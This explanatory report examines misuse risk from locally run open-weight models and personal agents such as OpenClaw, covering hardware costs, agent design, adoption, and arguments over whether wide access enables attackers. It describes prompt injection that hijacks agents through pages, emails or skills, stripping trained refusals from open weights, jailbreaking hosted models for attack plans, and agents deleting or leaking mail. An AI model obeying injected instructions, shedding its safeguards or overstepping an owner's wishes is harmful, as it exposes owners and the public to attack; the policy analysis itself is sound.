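# Misuse risk from cheap local language models and personal AI agents

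## What it takes to run a model and an agent at home

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of a word should come next and adding it. After enough training, it can answer questions, write software and work through plans. Most people use these models through a company's website or app, such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 it has also been practical for anyone to download a capable model free of charge and run it on a home computer. Since late 2025 people without technical training have been installing personal agents, which connect a model to tools such as email, files and a web browser so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

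Misuse risk, in the narrow sense, is the chance that someone deliberately uses these tools to do harm. Personal agents add a wider risk, because one with access to a mailbox or a company's files can do damage its owner never wanted.

### Weights, and where they run

Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and calculates with the weights. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Every request to such a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can log, filter or refuse the request, or ban the customer.

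A developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then copy, run or alter this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When it runs on hardware its user controls, it is a locally run model, and no company sees the requests. The only safeguards left are the refusals the developer trained into the weights, and a user with some skill can train those out.

People without the necessary hardware can rent a machine in a data centre by the hour and load an open-weight model onto it. The firm that owns the machine knows who is paying and can close the account, but it does not usually read or filter what the model writes. Renting therefore offers much of the privacy of running a model locally, though it leaves a billing record.

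### The memory arithmetic

Whether a home computer can run a model depends mostly on memory. For every token, or word fragment, that the model produces, the computer has to read through the weights, which is quick only if they are in fast memory. On a gaming PC this is the graphics card's memory, and on a recent Mac it is the memory that the main processor and the graphics processor share.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters fills 54 gigabytes, more than any gaming card holds. Users get round this by quantising the model, that is, rounding each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the sum is

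27,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13,500,000,000 bytes, or 13.5 GB.

The rounding costs some accuracy. The model also needs working memory, because it stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. Take a fairly standard design with 64 layers which stores, in each layer, eight pairs of 128-number lists per token at two bytes a number. Each token then takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, about 0.26 MB, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes a little over 8 GB. Weights and working memory together come to about 22 GB, which just fits a 24 GB card. (Newer designs store considerably less per token.)

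NVIDIA, which makes most of these cards, pairs models with hardware in a similar way in its guide *Install a local-first AI agent*. The first four rows of the table below follow the guide's pairings, and the last row applies the same multiplication to a model of the largest class.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | card with 6–8 GB |
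| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | card with 12–16 GB |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB | card with 12–16 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | card with 24 GB or more |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | server, or several costly machines linked together |

An open-weight model won't necessarily run at home. The largest have a trillion parameters or more, and sixteen of the biggest gaming graphics cards, with 32 GB of memory each, would barely hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

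Those cards have become very expensive. In mid-November 2026, the cheapest new RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, cost $6,599 at a large American retailer, more than three times its list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The 16 GB RTX 5080, which lists at $999, had reached $2,000 by late October, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026). Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, found cards 35% more expensive than three months before; in the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month.

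A small Apple desktop is now the cheaper option. *Mac mini 2026* (Tsai, 2026) lists the M6 version from $899 with up to 32 GB of memory and the M5 Pro version from $1,699 with up to 64 GB, though the larger memories cost extra. The M6 can read 170 GB per second from memory. Because it must read the weights for each token, a model with 13.5 GB of weights can produce at most 12 or 13 tokens a second. The M5 Pro reads 307 GB per second, which raises the limit to about 22. Some models run faster by using only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which NVIDIA recommends for its small desktop, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so it needs the memory of a large model but runs at roughly the speed of a small one.

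Running an agent also takes more powerful hardware than answering questions. OpenClaw is the most widely known agent framework, the software that connects a model to files, accounts, commands and schedules. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two fully upgraded Mac Studios or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at a cost of $30,000 or more. It says a single 24 GB card is suitable only for lighter prompts, with slower replies. NVIDIA, which sells the cards, recommends that same 24 GB class for OpenClaw without mentioning these limits. NVIDIA is probably describing what an agent needs to work at all, and OpenClaw what it needs to run comfortably. The model itself is free, but the full setup is cheap only for people who already own a good gaming PC. Anyone else has to buy hardware, which costs more in late 2026 than it did at the start of the year.

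### How an agent works

A model on its own can only write text. An agent framework turns some of that text into actions. Suppose the owner asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. The framework sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as "search email" or "edit calendar". The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to run it. The framework runs the tool and adds the result, in this case the appointment's details, to the conversation. The model then proposes the next step. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply instead of another tool request.

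Some locally run models format their tool requests incorrectly, writing them as plain text in square brackets. OpenClaw executes such a request only if the name in it exactly matches a tool that is available at that moment. Otherwise, it treats the request as ordinary text.

In OpenClaw, the loop runs inside the Gateway, a single program that stays on in the background of the owner's computer. The owner sends it messages through an ordinary chat app, and so can control a home computer from a phone while away. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack, WeChat and more than a dozen other supported apps. According to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, when a message arrives, the Gateway loads the conversation history, calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, saves the changes, and either replies or, by design, sends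 nothing.

The agent's character and memory are stored in text files. *Agents Unleashed* lists the main ones as SOUL.md, which holds rules for the agent's behaviour, USER.md, which holds facts about the owner, and TOOLS.md, which describes the tools. The program gives the model these files each time it runs, so the agent can "remember" things without any change to the model's weights. The owner and the agent can both edit the files, so an agent can rewrite its own rules. A bad instruction that gets into a file stays there for every later session.

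Two further features distinguish OpenClaw from a chatbot with tools. First, it can start work without a message from anyone. In early versions, the agent read a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md every 30 minutes and decided whether anything needed doing; the current documentation describes a scheduled "Proactive check" at the same interval. Second, it can use skills, which are downloadable add-ons for particular kinds of task. A skill is a folder with plain-language instructions, so writing one takes no programming. By March 2026, according to the UNU centre, volunteers had published more than 13,700 skills on ClawHub, the project's public catalogue, and an agent could search the catalogue and download a skill itself.

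OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so the owner chooses one, and that choice determines whether a company can see what the agent does. A journalist who set it up for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* chose Claude. The software ran locally on the device, as the article says, but Claude is a hosted model, so every request went to Anthropic. An owner can instead use a local model, or combine the two so that one takes over when the other fails. If the hosted model is the default and the local one is the fallback, a company sees most of what the agent does, but not the requests the local model handles.

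### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger made the first entry in OpenClaw's code on 25 November 2025. It began as a way of passing WhatsApp messages to a model. Its first public name was Clawdbot, which Steinberger changed to Moltbot under trademark pressure and then to OpenClaw. Few people noticed the project for some weeks, but early in 2026 it quickly became popular on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where users mark projects they like with a star. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors (Willison, 2026). Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on running the project, according to Fortune (2026). That day he announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

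In China, the software reached many people who were not programmers. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queueing one Friday in March outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, where its engineers installed OpenClaw on the laptops of students, retirees and office workers. "Raising a lobster" became the Chinese phrase for running an agent, after the red lobster in OpenClaw's logo.

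Others paid someone to install the agent for them. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026) found installers charging about 300 yuan for a remote session and 500 yuan (about $70) for a visit. The $36,000 in the headline is one person's boast on social media and deserves little weight. One Beijing installer, a former internet operations worker with no technical background, copied similar advertisements and was soon taking several orders a day, mostly from people in film, media, finance and technology. In such a case, neither the owner nor the installer who set the permissions can judge what the agent can do.

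The removals followed within weeks. Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found "uninstall OpenClaw" trending on a second-hand marketplace, where a Shanghai seller charged 299 yuan. That seller had completed just over ten jobs, so the trade may have been small. Users were responding to security warnings from the authorities and to the cost of running the agent. A blogger quoted in Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) put model fees at 30 to 80 yuan a month for light use of a cheap Chinese model and hundreds of yuan a day for the best models.

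Demand for OpenClaw continued after the craze ended. Later in March, The Information reported more than 400,000 downloads in one day, compared with a record of about 500,000. A machine-written Summify summary of a talk by Steinberger gives a peak of 4.7 million downloads in a week. The number of people with a working agent must be far lower, because one owner who reinstalls or updates the software, or one company server that does so automatically, adds many downloads. Filing a problem report or proposing a change to the code is a firmer sign of commitment, and more than 18,000 people had done so by August, according to Steinberger's figures as reported by The AI Corner.

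Installation has become much easier. In the spring, OpenClaw still required typed commands in a terminal window, and one of its maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 was released on 31 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, its setup program scans the computer for ChatGPT or Claude sign-ins, access keys and locally run models, then checks that the chosen one responds before saving it. The release also tightened security, though Dotson (2026), in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, adds that owners still have to protect their installations from the open internet.

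Large companies now offer similar agents that are easier to install. Tencent offered QClaw, a one-click version of OpenClaw, and Anthropic gave its Claude desktop app many of the same abilities. On 8 September Meta released Muse, a personal agent openly modelled on OpenClaw that needs no setup beyond installing an app. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) reports more than 250,000 daily users within the first week. Muse and Claude are hosted, so their makers can monitor and block what people do with them. Running a home agent on a local model, without that oversight, still takes money, patience or help from someone knowledgeable.

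### Four kinds of people

It helps to distinguish four kinds of people, because a measure that stops one kind may do nothing about another. The common terms "bad actors" and "ordinary users" each cover more than one group.

A skilled attacker already knows how to break into a network or run a large fraud. A model saves them time and may let one person do the work of several. Losing access to a hosted model is a nuisance, but they can rent a server, load an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what the attacker's existing tools allow.

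Most worries about wide access centre on the novice who wants to do harm but lacks the training. The risk from this person depends largely on uplift, which is how much better the novice does with a model than with a search engine, a textbook or an online forum. Hosted models may refuse the request, and their owners may notice a pattern and ban the account. A model modified to remove its trained refusals will not refuse, but a copy small enough to run at home is less capable than frontier models, the best of the day. Installing it is a minor obstacle because programs such as LM Studio load models through an ordinary graphical interface.

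A careless owner who means no harm may give an agent the whole mailbox to tidy, then find that it has deleted messages or sent private ones to the wrong people. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the request was harmless. Ordinary engineering safeguards can help. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for instance, asks by default before it edits a file and works in a sealed-off part of the computer. OpenClaw owners who want that kind of separation have been buying a second machine.

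The fourth person is an owner whose agent someone else has hijacked. A model receives its owner's orders and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a page, an email or a skill (prompt injection), and the agent may carry it out using the owner's passwords and at the owner's expense. This can happen to a careless owner or to one who followed all the advice. The attacker may be skilled or a novice and does not need a model.

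Download counts and queues are relevant to the risks from carelessness and hijacking, since each new installation is one more agent that can go wrong or be taken over by an attacker. They are poor evidence of how many people want to do harm. Running a model locally frees a malicious novice from a company's supervision. A well-meaning owner who does so for privacy faces a different risk, because OpenClaw's developers warn that small and heavily quantised models, the kind that fit on a home computer, are easier to hijack.

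## The case that wide access creates more dangerous people

People who worry about wide access are mostly thinking of malicious novices. They argue that far more people want to do serious harm than know how to do it. A capable model can supply the missing knowledge, and an agent can do part of the work. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company sees the requests. Once its weights are public, nobody can take them back.

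Two leading advocates of this view also value open-weight models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that it is hard to overstate how much good these models do by spreading power and enabling safety research. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, calls them one of the field's most valuable developments in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Both want developers to change how they release the models.

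### A lower bar

A small drop in the skill an attack requires could greatly increase the number of people able to carry it out. Suppose a million people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and their skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the attack takes skill three standard deviations above the mean, only 0.135% of them, or 1,350 people, can do it. If AI help lowers the requirement to two standard deviations, 2.275% of the same million can do it, or 22,750 people, about 17 times as many.

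The increase is so large because the bell curve thins out very quickly towards its edge. The calculation also assumes that skill and intent are independent, so the million are neither more nor less skilled than everyone else. The table shows how the result changes if that assumption, or the shape of the curve, is wrong.

| The million would-be attackers | Able at the old bar | Able at the new bar | Increase |
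|---|---|---|---|
| As skilled as everyone else | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17-fold |
| Half a standard deviation less skilled on average | 233 | 6,210 | 27-fold |
| Half a standard deviation more skilled on average | 6,210 | 66,800 | 11-fold |
| Average skill, but with more people at the extremes (a logistic curve) | 4,310 | 25,900 | 6-fold |

If would-be attackers are less skilled than average, fewer of them can succeed at either bar, but the increase is steeper. The example would therefore still show an increase even if it were quite wrong about how skilled these people are. Two other assumptions are more doubtful. The example assumes that AI lowers the bar by a full standard deviation, which only trials with novices can establish. It also assumes that would-be attackers lack only skill. Someone who never had the patience to learn a difficult technique may not have the patience to follow a model's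 instructions either, and may lack money, materials or nerve. The 1,350 who learned without AI have shown commitment, so those who could succeed only with its help may be less likely to try.

Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists and had a great deal of money. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Bergen concludes that even these terrorists, with real scientific knowledge, failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. If trained chemists did no better, a novice with a chatbot probably won't either. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, but a weaker reason to doubt simpler attacks that require less skill.

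Tech Against Terrorism tested another common objection, that a determined person could already find the information with a search engine, by comparing models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches. Hadley reports that 15 of 27 models gave more than the searches did at least once when asked about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hadley also thinks the objection wrongly assumes one decisive disclosure. A model that refuses to give a recipe may still help someone justify a target, talk them out of a doubt or respond as if the project were serious, and these small influences add up over a long exchange. If so, AI increases the number of people with intent as well as the number with skill, and the example above understates the problem. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, though the count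 does not show how many of the people involved would have gone ahead anyway.

### Doing the work unobserved

A novice who gets only advice must still carry out every step, but an agent can take over the steps that happen on a computer, such as researching a target, writing to victims or trying one way into a network after another. Hadley argues that a handful of committed people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaret and Clarke expect tools that make planning easier to be especially useful to followers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because these movements are highly decentralised and inspire people to attack in their name. Broekaret and Clarke are also wary of predictions of chaos.

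An agent cannot do the physical part of an attack. Someone still has to buy materials, handle them and travel to the target, and may fail or attract attention at any step. The argument about agents is therefore much stronger for fraud and hacking than for bombs.

The clearest evidence that it matters when nobody can monitor how a model is used comes from image generators, not language models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery online. It found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the software runs offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of moderation or detection.

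Researchers disagree about whether terrorists will make the same choice. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, accessible and reliable technology over sophisticated innovations, and that many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a frontier model with its refusals removed, running on private hardware, is cheap, simple and adaptable, and involves no account, no logs and no provider who can cut off access.

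However, the modified models that are cheap and simple to run at home are smaller than frontier models. Hadley concedes that an individual can't run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on home hardware, but calls this a logistics problem that disappears once someone offers a modified copy as an online service from a permissive country. The service's operator could see the requests, but might not want to report them.

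Hosted models are also far from secure. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, cites a November report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Its investigators got workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This weakens any claim that hosting alone keeps novices from getting help. Still, a company that misses one dangerous request may catch the next, while nobody is in a position to catch requests to a locally run model.

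### Releases that nobody can undo

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait, because holding back a harmless model only delays its release, while publishing a dangerous one cannot be reversed.

Testing on the day of release cannot show how dangerous a model may become, because people can retrain its weights or connect them to a better agent framework after the developer has lost control of them. Özcan and colleagues therefore do not treat the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Hadley points out that Anthropic can withdraw a hosted model such as Fable 5 if a government judges it a security concern, but no one can withdraw published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the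 Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

The argument is weaker when rival developers publish too. If another company will release an equally capable model in three months, withholding one delays access by only three months. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic's restrictions on its own models could not prevent that. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

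The permanence of a released model also has a benefit, because no company or government can take the model away from the people who rely on it. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute names preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models.

### The Belfer pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out what would have caused it. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) do this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October. The paper uses current evidence to examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two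 hypothetical scenarios.

In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper counted an event as major if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or did over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, since companies and government institutes already test for those dangers. Casper thinks a very large incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one.

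This last prediction rules out only a well-safeguarded hosted model, so it is weaker than it sounds. If a terrorist did get decisive help from such a model, many people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. The prediction can be proved wrong only if "poorly safeguarded" is defined in advance. A pre-mortem also assumes that the attack happens, so it is better for finding weak points than for estimating how likely an attack is.

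In an earlier talk, Casper suggested that developers could remove hazardous biology from the training data, try to break their own safeguards before publication and release a model in stages. He found that developers rarely report consistently on such choices. Casper also searched Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, for terms like "uncensored" and found some 7,000 models that users had trained to lack safeguards. Hadley would give duties to such sites and to the companies that run open-weight models for customers, which could check who is using modified models on a large scale. Hadley also complains that the American government's pre-release testing covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, with no apparent plan to measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism as such.

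### Guns, bombs and ordinary targets

A truck bomb that killed 60 people would pass the pre-mortem's casualty threshold but seems to fall outside its three categories. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that conventional weapons deserve about as much attention as biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics. Even modest help with these problems could lead to many more deaths. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

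Brobst compares pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by Brobst's count, and the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while the Islamic State attackers in Paris killed 130. Brobst attributes the differences in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The Boston comparison is weak evidence for the point about information. The Oklahoma City attack was in 1995, when few people used the web, and its perpetrators had military training. The Boston bombers, in 2013, had search engines and instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, but still built much cruder weapons. Training and preparation seem to have mattered more than access to information. An AI tutor might replace some of that training, but this comparison isn't evidence that it would.

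The point about priorities is still valid, and it makes wide access look more worrying. Brobst imagines militants in Africa who capture a Russian machine gun and use AI to translate the manual. Brobst wants AI companies to strengthen their safeguards against such requests and work with police to identify suspicious accounts. But a mechanic or a museum curator might ask for the same translation, and a user refused by a hosted model can switch to a local one. Ordinary attacks require less expertise than biological ones, so a model small enough to run on a home computer is more likely to help with them.

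### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiered release, in which a developer makes a model more or less open depending on how safe it has shown the model to be. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to evidence.

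Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with it but cannot copy the weights. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

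Hadley also argues that before publishing a frontier model, the developer should try to remove its refusals and report the result. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, a controlled release or no release may be the proportionate response. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test.

Restricting a model to vetted researchers is fragile because a single leak has the same effect as publishing it. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Licence terms offer even less protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Vetting also depends on every leading developer taking part, and nothing currently stops one company from publishing a model that another would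 consider too dangerous.

Many in the industry oppose any limits. In July 2026 Nvidia, whose chips run these models, organised an open letter against restricting open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it after some delay. Anthropic did not sign, but said it opposed a ban. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes the models good. Tiered release invites the same suspicion, because a strict enough standard of proof would amount to a ban.

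The scheme would at first change little for people running models at home, because it restricts only the most capable systems. But as developers learned to fit more ability into smaller models, a model that ran on one graphics card could cross a threshold that today only a server-sized model might reach. The institutes would then have to test small models too.

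## The case that access is not what limits harm

Sceptics accept that a model can teach novices things they didn't know, but deny that missing knowledge is what usually prevents an attack. Instructions for many crimes have been online for decades, and very few readers have acted on them, because committing a crime also takes practice, materials, money, nerve and a motive. If these are what limit harm, a free model that runs at home adds little danger, and restricting it would mostly hurt harmless users.

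### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate how much risk an open-weight model adds to what hosted models, search engines and older software already allow. They based it on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

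1. Name the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. If the comparison is with a hosted model, check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
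5. Estimate how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances or public figures |
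| Harm without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person; there are documented victims |
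| Ease of defence | Good, because defenders know their own systems better | Poor, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Better models will not upset the balance between attack and defence | Models already released will stay in circulation |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

They also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they call an MIT study of open models a cautionary tale because it didn't compare the models with hosted ones or a web search. Without that comparison, a researcher can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that it makes people more able to cause harm than they already were.

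However, an incomplete study leaves the added risk unknown, which doesn't mean the risk is low. The framework puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a danger, which is debatable because nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't cover dangers no one has thought of and offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

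### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who helped write the framework, made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to remain under human control. On misuse, they argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on context. Phishing, for example, involves gathering personal details from social media, picking targets, writing persuasive emails and using victims' passwords, but marketing departments also research people and write them persuasive emails. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They accept that trained refusals deter casual offenders.

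If that is right, an attacker gains little by switching from a hosted model to a modified one, since refusals were hardly an obstacle. The argument is strong for phishing but weak for nerve agents, because a request to make one is alarming in almost any context. It is also weakened by the fact that a hosting company can see everything an account has asked for, not just one innocent-looking request.

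The two returned to misuse in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They treat misuse separately from their economic argument. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, but an attacker can skip those steps. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They concede a good deal on hacking, since the early internet briefly put defenders at such a disadvantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and AI may do something similar to schools, hospitals and power grids. They concede less on biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how.

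### Obstacles that text does not remove

Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Broekaert and Clarke give the example of 3D-printed weapons. Anyone can download a manual, but making a weapon that works takes experience of designing, printing and testing. They also describe how the Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. The organisation still had its designs and motive. It was also under siege and would have been short of supplies, so the loss of skill may not explain the whole decline.

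A model can't supply materials. An agent could order them, but the seller still needs payment and a delivery address, and may refuse the order or report it.

Many people who might be able to cause mass harm have no motive to do so. According to CSIS, most terrorist groups have shown limited interest in biological weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. An epidemic might also kill their supporters, and they usually want political change, not destruction for its own sake. The exceptions are apocalyptic cults and the people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose.

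Fear of arrest discourages would-be attackers from practicing, and so from building tacit knowledge, because each test of a weapon may attract attention. A locally run model removes one risk from the planning stage, since no company can report the user's questions to the authorities. Broekaert and Clarke found a user of an Islamic State chat server recommending local chatbots for this reason. But buying chemicals or testing a device is still as risky as before.

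For fraudsters and extortionists, the equivalent obstacle is money laundering. Stolen money is of little use to thieves until they can spend it without being traced. They generally have to move it through other people's bank accounts or through cryptocurrency exchanges, many of which check identities. A model can explain how laundering works and help forge documents, but it can't provide a trustworthy accomplice with a bank account.

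An invented example shows why these obstacles matter so much. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps. The attacker must stay committed to the plan (a chance of 0.5), find and understand a method (0.1), make it work in practice (0.05), and get the materials and reach the target without arrest (0.2). The chance of completing all four is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 tries.

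Suppose a model explains the method so well that the second chance rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Success becomes nine times as likely, but its probability is still only 0.0045. Even a perfect explanation would raise it only to 0.005, or one in 200, because the other three steps are no easier.

The real gain might be smaller than ninefold. People who can work out a method unaided are probably better than average at making it work. Those who understand it only with a model's help are likely to do worse at the third step, which would lower the average chance of success at that step.

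But a low chance of success per attempt is reassuring only if few people try. If 2,000 people try, the model's help would lead to nine successful attacks instead of one. Some people may also try only because a model has made the plan look feasible.

### What terrorists have used so far

Terrorism scholars who doubt many of the predicted AI threats say attackers have long preferred cheap, reliable and familiar tools. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA timed many of its bombs with the Memopark, a cheap Swiss device that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. Even dynamite, which 19th-century bombers adopted eagerly, was an ordinary commercial product. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It says attackers stick with familiar weapons because a new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money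 and may expose the whole group.

The record of earlier warnings about new technology supports the scholars' caution. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without developing a serious operational capability. In 2009, President Obama warned of terrorists attacking the United States "from a few key strokes on the computer", but by May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

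Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from 19th-century newspapers to livestreaming. Islamic State supporters have likewise used AI mostly for propaganda and translation. Even there, some hesitated on religious grounds. After one supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, others debated whether the technology was permissible, and later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face.

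The historical record is less reassuring about the future. Broekaert and Clarke describe a typical sequence in which terrorists first use a technology badly, improve through repeated attempts, and only later become effective. The Islamic State developed its drones and car bombs this way. A few clumsy uses of AI could therefore be the start of the same process. Investigators also keep many foiled plots secret, so the count of known cases is incomplete.

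Terrorists' preference for cheap and familiar tools also becomes a weaker argument as AI becomes cheap and familiar. And terrorists are a small minority of the people who might misuse a model. Fraudsters and hackers have different aims and already do most of their work on computers.

### When the whole task is digital

The sceptical view is weakest for attacks that happen entirely on a computer, because an agent might help with every step. It can find a method, test it, try another if the first fails, and keep working after a person would lose patience. The table uses the same four invented chances and adds a case in which an agent gives moderate help with every step.

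| Help from AI | The four chances | Expected successes in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 | 1 |
| A great deal, with the second step only | 0.5, 0.9, 0.05, 0.2 | 9 |
| Some, with every step | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | about 29 |

Moderate help with everything does more than excellent help with one step, even though no step has become easy.

Repeating a digital attack can also cost almost nothing. A bomb-maker who fails may be injured or imprisoned, while someone whose phishing email fails can send another. If one in 2,000 emails succeeded, a million emails would produce 500 victims. The difficulty of laundering money still limits how much a thief can collect from them, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to wipe a company's files or humiliate a classmate.

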